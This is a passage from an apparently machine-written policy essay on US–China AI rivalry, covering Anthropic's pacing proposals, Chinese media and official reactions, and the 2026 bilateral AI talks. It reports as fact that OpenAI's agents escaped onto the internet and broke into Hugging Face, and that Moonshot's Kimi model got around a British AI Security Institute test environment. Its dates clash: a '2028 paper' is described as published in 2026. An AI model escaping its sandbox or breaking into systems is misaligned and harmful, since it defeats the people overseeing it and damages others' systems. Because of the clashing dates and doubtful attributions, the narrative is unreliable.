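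The public supports caution but also cares about the American lead in AI. Pew found that 43 percent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent thought it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54 against 34 percent), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to do so as those under 30. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority wanted both to keep the American lead and to slow China's AI development, which is roughly Anthropic's position. When voters had to choose, however, most put safety first. Competing with China also ranked low in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in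 ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

These polls mostly ask whether the United States should restrain its own companies. Someone who would accept strict American rules might still reject an agreement with Beijing, or might accept a slowdown only if China slowed down too. Amodei's third step depends on people with the second view, and a question that offers only a choice between rules and keeping the lead can't identify them.

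### What Chinese respondents think

Chinese people seem less worried about AI than Americans are. Lawfare cites a KPMG survey of 47 countries in which 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. An older survey, Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, found less support for a six-month pause than American polls did, in which 51 to 61 percent of Americans supported one.

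*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested what kinds of AI regulation people in seven countries prefer. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation to national regulation. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation and Americans had no clear preference, so support for international rules was weakest in the two countries whose agreement matters most.

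None of this measures how Chinese people react when Americans call the Chinese government a danger. Chinese respondents' preference for national rules could reflect distrust of the United States, but could just as easily reflect confidence in their own government or caution about criticising it to a pollster.

### How the race story reached Washington

The story of an AI race with China is older than Anthropic. Transformer's investigation, based on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, dates it to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The military contractors Palantir and Scale AI used the same argument to ask for more defence spending on AI, and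 both won large contracts.

In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration imposed its broad controls the next year. Transformer cites reporting that a few officials, including Chhabra, did much of the work on them. Transformer also names foundations and think tanks that shaped the administration's thinking, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which is Transformer's main funder.

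Companies have since used the story to ask for different things. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan, and used the country to argue for data centres and looser copyright rules, among other things. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same pattern among politicians and quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", not to adopt European-style rules. In explaining how to use its results, the polling group America's New Majority Project advised readers that the threat of Chinese leadership "can soften support for restrictions on AI development".

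Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race towards a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", because it misdescribes China's aims and could provoke the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument, that the actual race is mainly among American companies. On this view, the United States has been reacting to a Chinese effort that was much smaller and less focused on human-level AI than Washington supposed.

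This evidence shows who told the story and what they stood to gain better than it shows whether the story caused the policies, because officials also had military reasons to restrict chips. Some officials also seem to have believed the story. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who said every background conversation they had with Biden's senior staff came back to China. People who were using China only as a public excuse would have had less reason to keep raising it in private. Carnegie Endowment describes appeals to foreign threats as a long tradition in both American parties, so AI companies were using a method that already worked.

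### Anthropic's share

Anthropic's effect on American attitudes can't be isolated from that of other companies and officials. The story of an AI race with China was four years old when Anthropic was founded, and the main chip controls came two years before *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI makes the same argument as Amodei, that a more democratic world depends on democracies building very powerful AI first. Ideas and people have also moved from Washington to Anthropic. Amodei credited his entente strategy to a draft from the think tank RAND, and Chhabra came to the company from the White House.

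Anthropic's influence is probably greater among officials who work on chips than among the public. Transformer calls Amodei a key player in spreading the ideas behind the controls. But 74 percent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in AI company leaders, so his descriptions of China may persuade few voters directly.

Anthropic also wants something different from most of the others. Andreessen Horowitz invoked China to oppose safety rules, while Amodei warns about China and asks for binding safety rules. Researchers could test how this combination affects people by giving them his September essay with and without the passages on China. They could also tell some readers that an executive wrote it and others that a senator did. These experiments would measure the essay's effect on participants, but not on the officials who decide whether to negotiate.

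### Public attitudes and leaders' decisions

American policy has not followed the polls closely. In the Associated Press poll, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of it, but he continued to resist a slowdown because of China. If majorities that large don't make a president more cautious, a modest shift in public feeling about China may not change his policy much either.

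Ghosn and Bayram expect harsh language to affect leaders less than the public, because leaders have better information, but they didn't test this. Their examples are mixed. Reagan's language didn't stop him from signing the INF Treaty, but George H. W. Bush doubted Gorbachev until the Berlin Wall came down, despite steady evidence that Gorbachev had changed.

Public hostility could still limit what American leaders can do. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and senators who support one have to expect attacks. Transformer reports that when Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Such an attack can discourage other politicians even if most voters never hear about it.

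In the two-team race model, the enmity that matters while the United States leads is that of Chinese leaders. They don't answer to American voters, and surveys of the American public can't measure their enmity.

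## How China's officials, scholars and AI researchers responded

Chinese ministries, state newspapers, scholars and engineers have all responded publicly to Anthropic, and most were hostile, though nobody has surveyed China's leaders about the company. Some critics rejected Anthropic's policies and many distrusted its motives, but far fewer denied that advanced AI is dangerous.

### State media before the September essay

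About two weeks after the 2028 paper came out, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily published a response, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). In it, Liang and Hu complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures against China "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation". They didn't mention the six sentences in which Anthropic did support dialogue.

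Liang and Hu's article is mostly about money. They accused Anthropic of trying to make Chinese models look like products of American chips and copied answers, handicap its competitors, and get Washington's help selling American AI abroad. They cited a price comparison in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as comparable ones from OpenAI and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and advised the company to lower its prices. They also mocked it for advertising geopolitical analyst jobs at up to $295,000 a year. They explicitly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals, so they did not address its evidence about smuggled chips or how few safety results Chinese labs publish.

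The attacks had broadened by the end of August. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become synonymous with "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony". It cited the industry ministry's recent accusation that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a backdoor that could send users' locations and identities to remote servers without their consent. Chinese regulators had raised a similar fear about Nvidia's H20 chip a year earlier.

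According to Thorbecke, the same account also warned that safety talks with the United States could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Her column came out two days before Amodei's September essay, so the essay can't have created this suspicion, but people who already held it could now quote the essay.

### Official replies to the September essay

The mildest official reply came from Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who said that all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, ABC News reported. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, takes this as a dismissal of the slowdown itself. Guo could also have meant "fearmongering" about China, since the essay warned of dangers from both AI and China, and he also mentioned confrontation.

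The Commerce Ministry, which had called the essay proof of American "technological hegemony", was more concerned with trade. It also rejected the American agencies' accusations about distillation, saying that many AI companies use the technique and that the United States wanted to monopolize the industry. Stan remarks that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy. If Chinese officials do confuse the two, Amodei may have more influence in Beijing than in Washington, where Trump had dismissed his plan. But the ministry may have understood the difference and found the essay useful anyway.

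The strongest criticism came from Global Times, a state-backed tabloid. Its editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and exclude China from global AI governance, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The charge of exclusion fits Amodei's June essay better than the September one, as does Ryan's criticism of the coalition of democracies.

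In the editorial, Global Times also used safety to argue against Amodei, claiming that excluding China from global AI innovation would greatly increase "risks of loss of control". It attacked his remedy but accepted, at least for the sake of argument, the danger that the remedy was meant to address.

### Scholars and industry experts

Global Times also interviewed three experts for a news report on the essay. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called Amodei's language about China "hostile" and "groundless". He also found the plan contradictory, because Amodei admits that pacing will need China's cooperation but wants to restrict China's access to chips, computing power and models, and says he hopes to widen the American lead. This is the plainest Chinese statement of the objection that Anthropic's call to outcompete China conflicts with its support for safety cooperation.

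Liu Shaoshan, the Shenzhen robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that technology companies have strong short-term reasons to make AI seem more powerful, mysterious and even dangerous than it is. His claim gives people a reason to doubt Amodei's warnings as well as his motives.

Of the three, Xiao Qian works most directly on the subject, as vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. She said Amodei wanted to protect his company from Chinese open-source models, which compete with it on cost and performance. But she described commercial interest as one of several considerations behind his remarks on China, and the newspaper doesn't quote her as saying his fears about AI were false.

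These three interviews are a poor guide to what Chinese experts think in general. Global Times had already condemned the essay in its editorial, so it was unlikely to look for a scholar who would defend it.

In a longer essay published for a Chinese reading club later in September, Zhou Li (2026) describes the rivalry with American companies as a commercial contest between open and closed models. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu (Z.AI) publish their weights and charge a small fraction of what closed American models cost, which threatens companies that depend on closed models. Zhou also notes that the American military reportedly used generative AI to choose targets in Iran while the Pentagon was labelling Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and sees a deep conflict within the US government over who controls AI.

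Open weights make safeguards easy to remove, but they can also help defenders. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another Reuters report, published in The Straits Times, Hugging Face used a Z.AI model to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models were less useful.

### Engineers and AI researchers

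Chinese technologists were less angry with Amodei in early 2025. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* collected reactions to his essay on DeepSeek and export controls, many of them proud. One user of the social network Weibo complained that he still played down DeepSeek's achievements, but noted that he had also recognised the company as a new competitor. Some writers took his concern as proof that China had become a serious rival.

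Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates one of the earlier, harsher replies, by a Chinese AI engineer who argued that the dispute was really about technological sovereignty and economic power, and that DeepSeek's success was a predictable result of how AI progresses.

Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist, left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year. asiabits' *chinese ai star leaves anthropic over china rhetoric* reports that he gave Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers and its description of China as an "adversarial nation" as the key reason. His account doesn't show whether the ban or the language mattered more. Because he had worked inside an American lab, he could have been a useful go-between for researchers in the two countries.

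In February 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling its models. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes the replies. A column in the Chinese outlet Guancha called Anthropic hypocritical for complaining after training its own models on data scraped from the internet without permission. Anthropic had also claimed it could trace requests to individual researchers at Chinese labs. The column called this the most powerful advertisement for open-source AI, presumably because nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers. The technology site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic was invoking China to help itself in a contract dispute with the Pentagon.

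The strongest reaction came in September from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates his personal blog post. Liu writes *kernels*, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips, and he expected AI to match his skill within six months to a year. He kept working on AI because he thought other companies' models would end his career even if he stopped, leaving him "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

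Liu imagined one future in which AI makes everyone much richer, and another in which a few companies own most of the resources and keep the best AI for a tiny minority. He didn't trust OpenAI or Anthropic to prevent the second, and he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He wrote that this would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". He had stayed at DeepSeek because it gives its models away.

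Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but suspects that Liu considered it a fair reply to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. Liu and Amodei reason similarly: both think that stopping alone would be pointless because others would continue, and that it would be a catastrophe if the wrong people got the most powerful AI first. In the two-team race model, Liu's attitude to a victory by Anthropic would count as very high enmity. He is one engineer and doesn't set China's policy, but if many of his colleagues agreed with him, Chinese labs would be less willing to slow down while Anthropic was ahead.

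Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu's post in its comments and on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technologists gather, which is some sign that other Chinese researchers agree with him. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist", and some dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as tired alarmism. But people who comment on a viral post are not a fair sample of Chinese researchers. *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (박, 2026) reports that the post got more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then partly drew back, writing that he hadn't meant it to be about Anthropic and that it was only his personal opinion.

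Zhang has a theory about why feelings are so strong. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for a coordinated plot against China and to attribute American executives' actions to financial motives. They underestimate how sincerely some of those executives believe in liberal democracy. At a conference in Seoul, Zhang explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese man who had spent years around AI research, and the man found it almost too simple to believe. Chinese technologists, by contrast, had thought they shared ambitions with their American colleagues, and are now discovering that some of those colleagues see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

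If Zhang is right, Anthropic can't repair the damage just by persuading Chinese readers that it is sincere. Readers who learn that Amodei sincerely wants democracies to dominate AI have more to fear than those who think he only wants to sell more Claude subscriptions, and who might therefore expect a commercial compromise.

### Chinese officials on the danger

Chinese regulators were writing about loss of control well before Anthropic proposed slowing down. In September 2024 an AI safety framework prepared under the Cyberspace Administration of China said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. A year later the regulator published an expanded version, which discussed the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and added preventing loss of control to its principles. An expert commentary on the regulator's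 website said this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". People's Daily (2026), the Communist Party's main newspaper, later described security and controllability as one of four parts of his programme for global AI governance. The other three were open and innovation-driven development, learning between civilisations, and international solidarity.

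In May, Chinese regulators issued guidelines for AI agents that told developers to improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behaviour. The regulators named "operational loss of control" as a risk and said that users should have final authority over an agent's decisions. China hasn't proposed embedded evaluators, according to The Straits Times, but its standards allow companies to commission safety assessments from outsiders.

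However, the risks that worry the security services are mostly different from Amodei's. On 13 September, the day after his essay, state security minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI, which Caixin (2026) presented as a call to speed up AI governance. Chen listed six kinds of risk, according to a summary on the financial site JRJ (2026):

- *Political security.* Hostile forces use fake videos and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up opposition.
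- *Cyberattacks.* Models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it cheaper and easier to attack China's infrastructure.
- *Espionage.* Foreign agencies collect data with AI, and Chinese users leak secrets by typing them into foreign products.
- *Technological monopoly.* Some countries restrict other countries' access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
- *Social governance.* Opaque algorithms and corrupted data increase bias, and the law can't keep up.
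- *Warfare.* AI helps armies gather intelligence, choose targets and make decisions.

None of the six risks is loss of control, though a system that escaped could make several of them worse. China's state security minister lists American technology controls among them, a policy that Anthropic promotes for the sake of safety. He also treats Mythos as a threat, so an official Chinese document shows the security dilemma that critics warned about.

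Lee, who works at the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, reads Chen's article as part of a Chinese debate between control and speed, whereas Americans argue about safety and speed. Party officials worry that AI could weaken their hold over information and public order, but also want people to adopt it quickly. The government's "AI+" programme aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and better domestic technology to address the risks, and didn't suggest slowing down.

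The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it harder to tell whether an official is worried about AI escaping human control or about the Party losing control of the public. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

China has specialists in the dangers that concern Anthropic. The Shanghai AI Lab has set "yellow lines" and "red lines" for frontier models, and Chinese academics have joined international statements on the risk of extinction. Lee thinks these people have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. Chinese developers usually worry more about their models producing forbidden political content than about a catastrophe some years away, because such content could put them out of business now.

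Some people in China also think the state could simply stop a dangerous AI. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes Beijing's possible response as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. That would be a poor defence against a system that had already copied itself abroad. OpenAI's agents showed that they might do this when they reached the internet in July. In August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around a test environment built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

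### The *Qiushi* essay

In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much stronger warning. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. The Chinese phrase translated as "intelligence explosion" is a little ambiguous, and some readers take it to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

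Qing's essay is the best Chinese example of taking the safety argument seriously while rejecting the chip controls. Qing argues that AI risks cross borders so quickly that no country can handle them alone. But Qing says "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States above all, have imposed repeated rounds of export controls, split the global AI supply chain and formed small clubs outside the United Nations. In Qing's view, this has lowered trust between the major powers and made it harder for them to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

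This is almost the opposite of Anthropic's claim that a larger American lead would improve the prospects for engagement. A Chinese party journal has an obvious interest in blaming American policy, and the essay gives no evidence that China would have accepted joint risk assessments without the controls. But the essay was written for Party members, not foreigners, and its complaint about the controls is probably close to what Chinese negotiators would say.

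Qing's proposals include sharing tools that detect risks and fake content, setting safety red lines, coordinating emergency responses, and giving developing countries computing power and training. Qing also argues that each country should be free to choose how it regulates AI. The main forums would be the UN and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China helped set up in Shanghai in 2026.

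Qing recommends that countries that don't trust one another start with the easiest subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Amodei would also start with the easiest agreement, but he has in mind a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Cooperation on Qing's subjects might build some trust, but it wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement, and Qing doesn't ask anyone to slow down. If an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, as the essay says, Qing's gradual approach might take too long.

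The warning seems to have been deliberate. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website republished the part of the essay that contains it. The website left out the later passage about export controls but linked to the full text. However, jacquesthibs notes that some readers consider the essay the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

### Less trust, or less interest in safety?

If hostility to Anthropic had put Chinese officials off AI safety, they should have said less about loss of control as the attacks on the company increased. Instead both increased during 2026:

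| Period in 2026 | Chinese reaction to Anthropic or US policy | Official statements on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| May | State newspaper attacks the 2028 paper | Rules for AI agents name it as a risk |
| July–August | State-affiliated account accuses Anthropic of surveillance and hegemony | Xi says AI must stay under human control |
| September | Two ministries and Global Times reject Amodei's essay | New version of the safety framework includes it |
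| November | *Qiushi* blames export controls for lost trust | *Qiushi* warns of a threat to human survival |

The evidence suggests that officials became less trusting of the Americans making proposals, but not less interested in safety. It can't show what would have happened without the hostility. Chinese officials might have moved further or faster if American warnings hadn't come with demands for chip controls. The incidents of 2026 probably also made them more worried, whatever they thought of Anthropic.

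A state-run news site carried *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), an October interview with Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect. Miailhe cited estimates that AI has a 20 percent chance of destroying humanity and called for slowing the race. He said the United States and China would have to agree on what not to do, since nobody would slow down alone. He suggested they begin with shared limits on loss of control and misuse, and with ways to detect and respond to incidents.

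Miailhe's call for a mutual slowdown is close to Amodei's third step, but he made it at a forum in China, praised China's safety framework and didn't ask for chip controls. A Chinese outlet was willing to print this call from a foreigner. One interview doesn't show that officials agreed with him, or how much his politeness and the omission of chip controls each affected the outlet's decision to print it.

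Anthropic fared worse among engineers. Some of the people who praised Liu's post dismissed both Amodei and the AI dangers he warns about, so distrust of him seems to have spread to his message. Liu himself worried about where AI was taking society, but he was more afraid of a few companies controlling AI than of people losing control of it. The more Chinese researchers associate safety with Anthropic's politics, the harder it may be for the small group of Chinese safety specialists to persuade their colleagues.

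Chinese labs also don't seem to be slowing down voluntarily. Jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to believe in human-level AI but not in superintelligence, which would help explain why they see the danger as less urgent.

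*How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) compares AI safety with climate change. Chan argues that Chinese leaders weren't always convinced that climate change was dangerous but reached a turning point in the late 2000s. They now cut emissions by more than energy security alone would require, moving away from coal even though China has plenty of it. He thinks AI safety will similarly have to become their own priority rather than a foreign demand. On this view, tests showing that a Chinese model can escape its sandbox might persuade Chinese officials more than another essay by Amodei.

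### What state-controlled media can reveal

State media are fairly good evidence of what the Party allows people to say and what it wants foreigners to hear. When *Qiushi* publishes a warning about human survival, officials across China learn that the subject is respectable. The same warning in *Global Times* would mean less, because the tabloid often publishes things for effect.

They are much worse evidence of what leaders privately believe or would accept in a negotiation. No Chinese ministry called for a slowdown in response to Amodei, but outsiders can't tell whether leaders oppose one, haven't decided, or don't want to reveal their position before bargaining. The silence of Chinese critics of official policy is just as hard to interpret. Even Liu broke off a sentence about communism because he was worried about the censors. His attack on Anthropic stayed online, and the state-owned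 outlet Yicai covered it sympathetically, which suggests that officials didn't mind it, but not that they asked for it.

China's public language can also be misleading, as it was in the autumn of 2026. Ten days after the Foreign Ministry complained of fearmongering, Xi was in Washington, where the two governments agreed to further talks on AI risks. That was probably more than Global Times's coverage would have led readers to expect.

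In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears from Americans: the United States can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't. Many of them first tell him that they aren't experts on China. Their claim that China won't slow down has less support in Chinese public statements than they assume, since officials have rejected Amodei's terms without saying what they would do if the United States offered better ones.

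## What US–China talks on AI have produced

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI while the United States tightened its chip controls and American executives warned about China. The talks lapsed for about two years but produced a first, small agreement in 2026, which suggests that rivalry does not make cooperation impossible.

### Before 2026

In November 2023, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limits on it. The Biden administration had widened its chip controls about two weeks before the summit. Later in November, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI.

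The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Chhabra, who now works for Anthropic, led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. The Biden administration never held a second round. Amodei may have been thinking of Geneva when he told ChinaTalk in 2025 that American officials had found little Chinese interest in AI safety.

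In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. As far as outsiders know, the agreement did not require either government to change what it was doing or give them a way to check each other's compliance.

### From Beijing to New York

Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and officials planned to follow up with a dialogue on AI in September. In July, China's Foreign Ministry said it was ready to carry out the two leaders' "important consensus" on AI, according to National Business Daily, which did not specify what they had agreed.

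Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes how both sides hinted at their aims before the September meeting. Bessent, who would lead for the United States, wanted guardrails to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. According to Reuters, Washington also wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and suggested that American and Chinese labs "police themselves" and share information.

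The Chinese hints came from the CCTV-affiliated account that had accused Anthropic of surveillance and hegemony. Many observers read its post as Beijing's conditions for the talks. The account wanted negotiators to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of seriously harmful capabilities. It also wanted the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies too. It asked why China should restrict its models "with companies like Anthropic in existence", and called for outside audits of how such companies identify their users. Anthropic's reputation in China was therefore part of the argument before the talks began, but this complaint was about surveillance, not the company's support for chip controls.

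The Center for American Progress thought the United States had mostly met the condition about its own companies. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from 2028. The federal government had also used export controls to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks. Its framework for releasing frontier models exempted Chinese open-weight ones, but the framework was secret, so Chinese officials could not confirm how strictly it treated American companies.

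The think tank wanted the American delegation to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and then ask directly whether China would consider ways of pacing AI development. It argued that the Communist Party had a selfish reason to listen, because the Party probably thinks it has its own labs under control and so has more to fear from an American company that rushes out a model it can't control. It also warned both delegations not to spend all their time on distillation and export controls.

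Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and discussed trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry had condemned Amodei's essay about a week earlier, but that evidently didn't stop it from talking to the American government.

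The AI dialogue took place within trade talks, where the same officials were also bargaining over tariffs. This makes it harder to keep safety separate from economic disputes, but it could help if the two governments ever want to trade chips for limits on AI.

### The Washington summit

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. Ten days before it began, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins". During the visit he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and guard together against the misuse of AI.

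The two governments then published separate summaries of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely. Each announces a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. There are two differences:

- *The name.* The White House called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the term Trump prefers. It said the leaders had agreed to use this term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese government's summary says "AI" throughout.
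- *The date.* The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

The difference in name matters little now, because American officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. It could matter a great deal in a treaty, because superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people. A limit on superintelligence in that sense would apply to no existing model, while a limit on AI could apply to thousands.

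Neither summary mentions loss of control, pacing or any restriction on either country's companies. The summit also produced a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank. Wang thought the emphasis on lower-level contacts was an effort to make relations more durable. Such contacts could survive a quarrel between Trump and Xi that might end a personal understanding between them.

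### The White House accord

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of checks it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
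2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary, but it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually turn these measures into law. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

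Amodei wants more than the accord requires. It does not require outside auditors to have as much access as embedded evaluators, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI.

The accord might still help a little with China. Beijing had asked, through the CCTV-affiliated post, whether American companies would submit to outside audits, and six of them had now promised to. However, a Chinese official would have to trust the companies to keep that promise, since they choose how to carry it out and no law punishes them for stopping. The accord also fits an idea Washington reportedly raised before the New York talks, that labs in both countries should police themselves. Self-policing is easy for both governments to accept because neither has to inspect anything, but without inspections neither would have much assurance about the other.

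### Shenzhen

In a speech about the next round on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. This is more specific than anything in the September summaries. Comparing tests would also help with pacing, because any agreement to slow down at a dangerous capability needs a shared way to recognise that capability.

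The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' summit.

Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump named super intelligence as an area for more cooperation, along with farm products and energy. At the APEC meeting the same day, he opposed global regulation of AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two positions are compatible if by cooperation he means a bilateral arrangement without binding rules, which is what the two governments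 had agreed on so far.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China understands it the same way, the agreement extends the 2024 understanding from nuclear weapons to major military operations.

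Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, although it is consistent with what Xi said about human control. Its terms are vague. An officer is "involved" whether they spend ten seconds or a day reviewing a list of targets chosen by AI, and neither government could tell from outside how carefully the other was checking. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither Xinhua nor Bessent described one in those terms.

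It isn't clear whether the dialogue planned for November took place. As of 17 November, it was still due. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting and Bessent's remarks afterwards describe what the leaders discussed, but not a separate session between officials. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may have treated the leaders' own conversation as the next exchange. If they postponed the session, the new chip rule is one possible reason, but no public information links the two.

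In the same interview, Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. His position is roughly the same combination of policies that Anthropic supports, although his government had dismissed Anthropic's plan.

### How far the incident channel goes

The best argument for the channel is that it could help contain an AI accident, however hostile the two governments are. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and break into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation and help the hospital's engineers stop the agents.

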